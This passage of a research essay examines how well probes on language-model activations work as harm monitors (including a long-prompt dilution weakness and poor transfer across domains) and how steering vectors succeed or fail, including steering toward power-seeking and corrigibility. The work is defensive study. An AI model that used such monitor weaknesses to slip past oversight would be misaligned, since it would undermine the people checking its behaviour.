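| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
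| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The methods in the first two rows compute the same kind of linear score for each token. Averaging the scores over a long prompt hides a short harmful request, because 500 harmful tokens among 900,000 contribute less than 0.06% of the average. Taking the highest moving average detects the request, but it also scores every harmless prompt by its most suspicious passage. It raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average.

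The interference example predicts a rise like the one from 1% to 13.55%, but pooling explains it more directly. If errors on different tokens were independent, even a hundredfold increase in length would turn 1% into about 63%, so errors within the same prompt must be strongly related. Measuring interference itself would require holding the number of tokens fixed and varying how many concepts each activation carries.

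The windowed attention probe avoids both problems without long training prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about reduced errors further, although the error bars are wide.

Anthropic's system relies on a linear probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a probe on it to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the most suspicious passages. For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

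On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of harmful attempts. It outperformed one fine-tuned language model and almost matched a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

In the production version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together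 they did better than two language-model classifiers.

These results are strong for a linear readout and consistent with the theorems. Help with a weapon is close to a single category, which needs only one direction. The worst-case bounds may not matter here either, since a monitor has to read only one concept, on the inputs people actually send.

Transferring a probe to new kinds of data is harder. Sadhu and colleagues built a probe from the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. Its mean AUROC across eleven datasets was 0.849 when they fitted it on the same dataset and 0.728 when they left that dataset out, and a word-counting model also scored 0.728. The threshold transferred even less well than the direction. With one fixed threshold across domains, false alarm rates rose as high as 77 to 94%.

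### What non-linear probes add

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended a linear probe with products of up to five coordinates of the average activation. They trained it on prompts from WildGuardMix, a large set labelled harmful or harmless, and tested it on about 1,700 others. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

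| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Hidden-layer network | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points. For Gemma it used 1.38 million parameters instead of 5,377, although it needs the higher terms only when the lower ones leave the answer uncertain. On Qwen, it gained 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training collection but almost nothing on the test prompts.

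Some gains were larger. In Gemma, accuracy rose by almost ten points for requests about individuals' private information and for stereotypes and discrimination. On ToxicChat, a separate dataset, the probe wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, down from 12.5%, but on a dataset from OpenAI that share barely changed, from 32.6% to 32.0%.

The geometry implies that the extra capacity should help most with relations that the model has not already computed, and least with single categories. The small gains on general harmfulness fit that prediction. The privacy and discrimination results might fit it too, because the answer can depend on who is involved as well as on what the user asks. But Oldfield and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the test set has few prompts for each kind of harm.

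The nine public datasets in Kramár and colleagues' study offer a more suggestive pattern. These are median AUROC scores for eight of them:

| Dataset | Linear, average over tokens | Logistic regression | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three news topics | 0.97 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
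| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Kramár and colleagues attribute the weak results in the first column to training settings designed for much larger probes. Poor settings alone do not easily explain why the same probe did as well as logistic regression on news topics. Many words separately reveal a topic, whereas the virtue ethics test requires judging whether a character trait fits a short scenario, which depends on both together. A probe that averages over tokens adds up a separate score for each one, so it should do poorly on this kind of judgment unless most tokens already reflect the answer.

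Logistic regression is linear too, and its 0.99 on virtue ethics suggests that the model had already combined scenario and trait into a direction. Similarly, Ding and Zhang's linear probe for causal questions found the answer that the story supported even when the model gave the wrong one. Attention probes improved on logistic regression by four points or less everywhere except commonsense morality, where they gained eleven. They also pass each activation through a small non-linear network first, so the gain could have come from that network or from the choice of tokens.

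A direct test would cross rules with scenarios in both the training and test data, hold out some rules, and compare two probes. One would be linear in the activation at the end of the text, and the other would use the inner product of the activations at the rule and at the conduct. If the linear probe succeeded on new rules, the model would already have computed the relation between rule and conduct. If only the pairwise probe succeeded, the accuracy the linear probe lacked would come from the interaction between the two activations, as the geometry predicts. If both failed, a monitor would probably have to let the model reason about the rule before reading anything.

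## What do the limits mean for steering?

Steering has to move an activation to a place where the rest of the network will use it correctly, while a monitor only has to read the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it, and list both as versions of the linear representation hypothesis. A structured concept is harder to change than to read because a steering vector adds the same displacement to every activation, but the displacement needed can depend on where the activation starts.

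### One vector for a whole tree

In the exact squared-distance embedding of a tree, each item is the sum of the perpendicular edge vectors on its path from the root. We move from bird to animal by subtracting the animal–bird edge vector, and from plant to organism by subtracting the organism–plant edge vector. These displacements are perpendicular, so no single vector moves every item up one level.

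A natural compromise is the average of all the upward steps, which in the organism tree is (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¼). Adding it to bird, at (1, 0, 1, 0), gives a point still closest to bird. At twice the strength, the point is equally far from bird, animal and organism. Beyond that it is closest to organism, so it reaches the root without ever being closest to animal alone. The same happens in any tree, because an item stays closest to its original position until every coordinate has dropped by ½, after which it is closest to the root. With 82,000 concepts, the point has to move a distance of 143 before this happens, although an item twenty levels deep is only 4.5 from the root.

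A depth probe would not detect this failure. The four coordinates add up to an item's depth, and adding the average upward step lowers that sum by exactly 1 for every item. A steering vector can therefore change a probe's reading by the intended amount without moving any item to its parent.

Swapping siblings works better. Subtracting the vector for bird's edge and adding the one for fish's edge moves bird, (1, 0, 1, 0), to fish, (1, 0, 0, 1), and leaves the "animal" coordinate at 1. But the same change moves plant to (0, 1, −1, 1), where the "fish" probe reads 1 and the "animal" probe reads 0. No item in the tree has that combination, so training would not have prepared the network to handle it.

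### A linear map from child to parent

A linear map can send every item to its parent, because the positions of the non-root items are linearly independent and a linear map can take any values on linearly independent vectors. The positions are independent because no weighted sum of them is zero unless every weight is zero. If some weights are non-zero, the deepest item with a non-zero weight is the only one that contributes the edge vector directly above it, since only its descendants share that edge and they all have weight zero. That edge vector therefore remains in the sum, so the sum cannot be zero.

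The map replaces each edge vector with the one above it and deletes those that touch the root. For example, bird is the sum of organism–animal and animal–bird. The map deletes the first and turns the second into organism–animal, which is the position of animal. However, the same proof also gives a map that sends each item to a randomly chosen one, so a perfect fit on a small tree is not evidence of a hierarchy.

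Once the non-root items outnumber the dimensions, their positions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. A linear map from items to their parents exists only if the same weighted sum of the parents is also zero. The three-dimensional layout that places a tree's items on a parabola fails this test. A linear map that sends both animal and plant to organism must send the whole line through them to organism, and one that sends both bird and fish to animal must send the whole line through them to animal. In the plane of the parabola, these lines have slopes of 10 and 8, so they cross, and the map would have to send the crossing point to both organism and animal.

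Random edge vectors allow an approximate map, but interference from all the other edges adds up. For 82,000 concepts at width 4,096, the simple edge-replacing map would send an item twenty levels deep to its parent's vector plus noise more than four times as long. Maps for single levels, like those Sakata and colleagues used in their interventions, each have fewer items to fit.

### The January step applied to July

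If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and each later month 30 degrees further counterclockwise, then February is at (0.866, 0.5) and the step from January to February is (−0.134, 0.5). July is at (−1, 0), and adding the same step gives (−1.134, 0.5). This point is 0.27 from June, 0.52 from July and 1.04 from August, so the step moves July back toward June instead of forward to August.

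The vector moves December, January and February forward by one month and July, August and September back by one. April and May stay closest to themselves, and the other four months end up midway between two neighbouring months. Averaging the twelve steps from each month to the next does not help either, because they add up to zero.

A rotation by 30 degrees moves every month to the next. It is again a linear map, and sends (*x*, *y*) to (0.866*x* − 0.5*y*, 0.5*x* + 0.866*y*), which takes July to (−0.866, −0.5), the position of August. *Angular Steering* (2025) uses rotations in a two-dimensional plane to control a model's behaviour, and shows that adding a vector and deleting a direction are special cases.

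In a real model, the rotation also needs the right centre. *Spokes, not a Ring* measured weekdays in web text and found that, in units of the ring's radius, activations for the same day scatter by 0.65, while neighbouring days are 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter comes from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together, and removing that shift reduces the scatter to 0.23. The shift doesn't affect a vector from Monday to Tuesday, but by these figures a one-day rotation about the average centre would typically miss by about 0.53, more than half the distance between neighbouring days.

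According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition, so it may not rotate a representation around the ring. Intervening on the numbers it adds might therefore work where intervening on the ring does not.

### One vector and a set of preferences

If a network ranks items by a score *w·x*, adding *v* to one item's activation raises its score by *w·v*. This can move the item anywhere in the ranking. Adding *v* to every item's activation leaves the ranking unchanged, because all the scores rise equally. The preferences cannot form a cycle in either case, since each item still has a single score.

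The result is different if the network compares items with the antisymmetric inner product *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁. Suppose A is at (4, 0), B at (2.5, 0.87) and C at (2.5, −0.87). The ranking is then consistent, because C beats A, A beats B, and C beats B. Adding the vector (−3, 0) to all three centres the triangle on the origin, and the ranking becomes a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three scores around the cycle add up to 2.6 before and after the shift, so the readout already had a cyclic part, and the vector only made it show in the ranking. Adding a vector cannot create a cyclic part for items on a straight line, because that total is zero for them.

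### Uneven effects across inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, they used 250 examples to compute a vector in Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting the average activation for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it. They measured how the vector changed the log-odds of the desired answer on 500 new questions. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the desired answer's probability and the other answer's.

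Steering had a positive effect on average, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. Steering worked best where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and where the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector.

These predictors fit the geometric account. If each input needs a different displacement, the differences point in different directions and their average suits few inputs. The months are the extreme case. But the differences would also vary in direction if the model had no representation of the behaviour, or if unrelated features of the examples affected them more than the behaviour did. Low agreement among the differences therefore shows that one vector summarises the examples badly, but not that the concept lies on a curve or a tree.

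In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same data, Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. Having too few examples is not the main cause of the unreliability. In most sets, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

### Poor estimates, wrong layers and large steps

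A stable estimate can still be a poor steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the difference of averages with single vectors trained directly on the desired outputs. On a classification task about psychopathic personality, unsteered models scored 50%. The difference of averages raised this to only 53% in Gemma-2-9B and 55% in Qwen-2.5-7B, while trained vectors raised it to 97 to 99% and 88 to 98%, respectively. Both methods add one fixed vector, so in this case the geometry did not prevent a single vector from working. The gap was smaller for power-seeking, where the difference of averages scored 2.95 out of 4 in Gemma and trained vectors scored 3.30 to 3.62.

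How well steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's own output matrix to activations at each layer and recorded how often this gave the correct next word. Across 24 two-way concepts in five models, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering was easy for which continent a place belongs to, but not for whether a number is odd or even.

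In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards factual answers failed at the middle layer, a common default, but worked at late layers. A small non-linear network could recover most of the answers from the middle layer, so Billa infers that the model encodes them non-linearly there. However, the test measures only whether the information aligns with the output matrix. A concept could be encoded linearly, along a direction that later layers have yet to convert into an answer.

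Steering can also fail simply because the intervention is too strong. Xu and colleagues found that log-odds rise almost in proportion to the strength of a small intervention, then level off. The model writes the most coherent, relevant text near zero strength, and its writing gets worse as the intervention becomes stronger in either direction. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that the model normally uses. Their formula fits the measurements closely, but because it has separate shape parameters for positive and negative strengths, many explanations could produce an equally good fit.

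*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one over random weights and steering vectors, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. The result holds even for tiny steering steps, which are often harmless, so leaving the set of activations that prompts can produce is not enough to cause a failure. The distance from that set must also matter.

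### Why one vector often works

Steering often works well despite these problems. For instance, the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B gave almost complete control over the model's choices between two tasks. Goodfire, whose researchers advocate curved methods, calls linear models of representations "surprisingly powerful".

One reason is that almost any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. If *f*(*x*) is the log-odds of some behaviour, then for a small strength α,

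*f*(*x* + α*v*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + α *g·v*,

where *g* is the direction in which *f* rises fastest at *x*. The error grows roughly with α². One vector therefore works if the step is small and *g* points in a similar direction for all the inputs that matter. The January step meets these conditions in winter and fails in summer.

Many common steering targets also require only simple geometry. To make a model refuse more often or sound more cheerful, the vector only has to move activations from one broad group towards another, not send thousands of items to thousands of different parents.

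In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) modelled steering as a shift in log-odds that depends on the vector's strength but not on the input. For five personas in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones on held-out data. They chose personas that language models pick up quickly from examples, so these may be unusually easy to steer.

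A uniform shift in log-odds changes probabilities unevenly. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7%. This alone could account for some of steering's apparent unreliability. It cannot explain Braun and colleagues' result, though, because they measured log-odds directly and still found shifts in the wrong direction.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, the vector that steering adds can depend on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, estimates an activation's position *z* on a fitted curve γ and then adds γ(*z* + α) − γ(*z*). On a straight line, this difference is the same everywhere. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from unlabelled activations. Other researchers fit a linear map plus a constant that carries one group of activations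 onto another. *Steering by Influence* (2026) reviews this approach. Such a map can perform both the month rotation and the child-to-parent step in a small tree.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities were from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

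| Concept | Deviation from normal outputs, straight path | Deviation, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curved path, the model's output moved through the intermediate answers in order. Along the straight path, probability often jumped between distant answers, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. When the concept was months, the curve explained 75% of the variation in the paths they found, compared with 32% for a straight line. When it was ages, the figures were only 47% and 24%.

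A flat circle does not by itself predict teleportation. The straight line from January to May passes closest to February, March and April in turn, although it cuts inside the circle. Perpendicular steps do predict it. If two items are *m* perpendicular steps apart, a point a fraction *t* of the way between them has a squared distance of

*k*(1 − *t*)² + (*m* − *k*)*t*²

from the item *k* steps along. This is linear in *k*, so the nearest item is always one of the two ends, except for a tie at the midpoint. The exact squared-distance embeddings of trees and cycles have this property, but so do points at equal distances from one another. Teleportation is therefore evidence against a flat circle if the model simply picks the nearest month, but it does not identify the geometry.

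The two paths in this experiment start and end at the same activations, so following the curve helps only if the intermediate answers matter. Following the curve also requires knowing the order of the items. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, where no such order is obvious and the output is a whole text.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) did test behaviours of this kind. Its method maps activations into a space of polynomial features, moves them in a straight line there, and maps them back, so the step in the original space is curved and depends on the input. On artificial data, it matched straight steering when curvature was low and did much better when curvature was high.

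In two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method did better than the straight one in ten of sixteen comparisons, worse in five, and tied in one. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight method. But in the same model, a judge's score for rudeness rose by only 26 points with the curved method, compared with 86 for the straight one.

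Raval and colleagues also found that, for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in Llama, different regions of activation space need different steering directions. The straight method still did slightly better than the curved one, at 21 points against 17, so varying directions were not enough to give the curved method an advantage.

Raval and colleagues' largest gain was for corrigibility in Phi, where the straight vector added 2 points and the curved method added 93. This is weaker evidence for curvature than it looks, because the straight vector was again a difference of averages. Xu and colleagues closed a similar gap with a trained straight vector, which Raval and colleagues did not include in their comparison.
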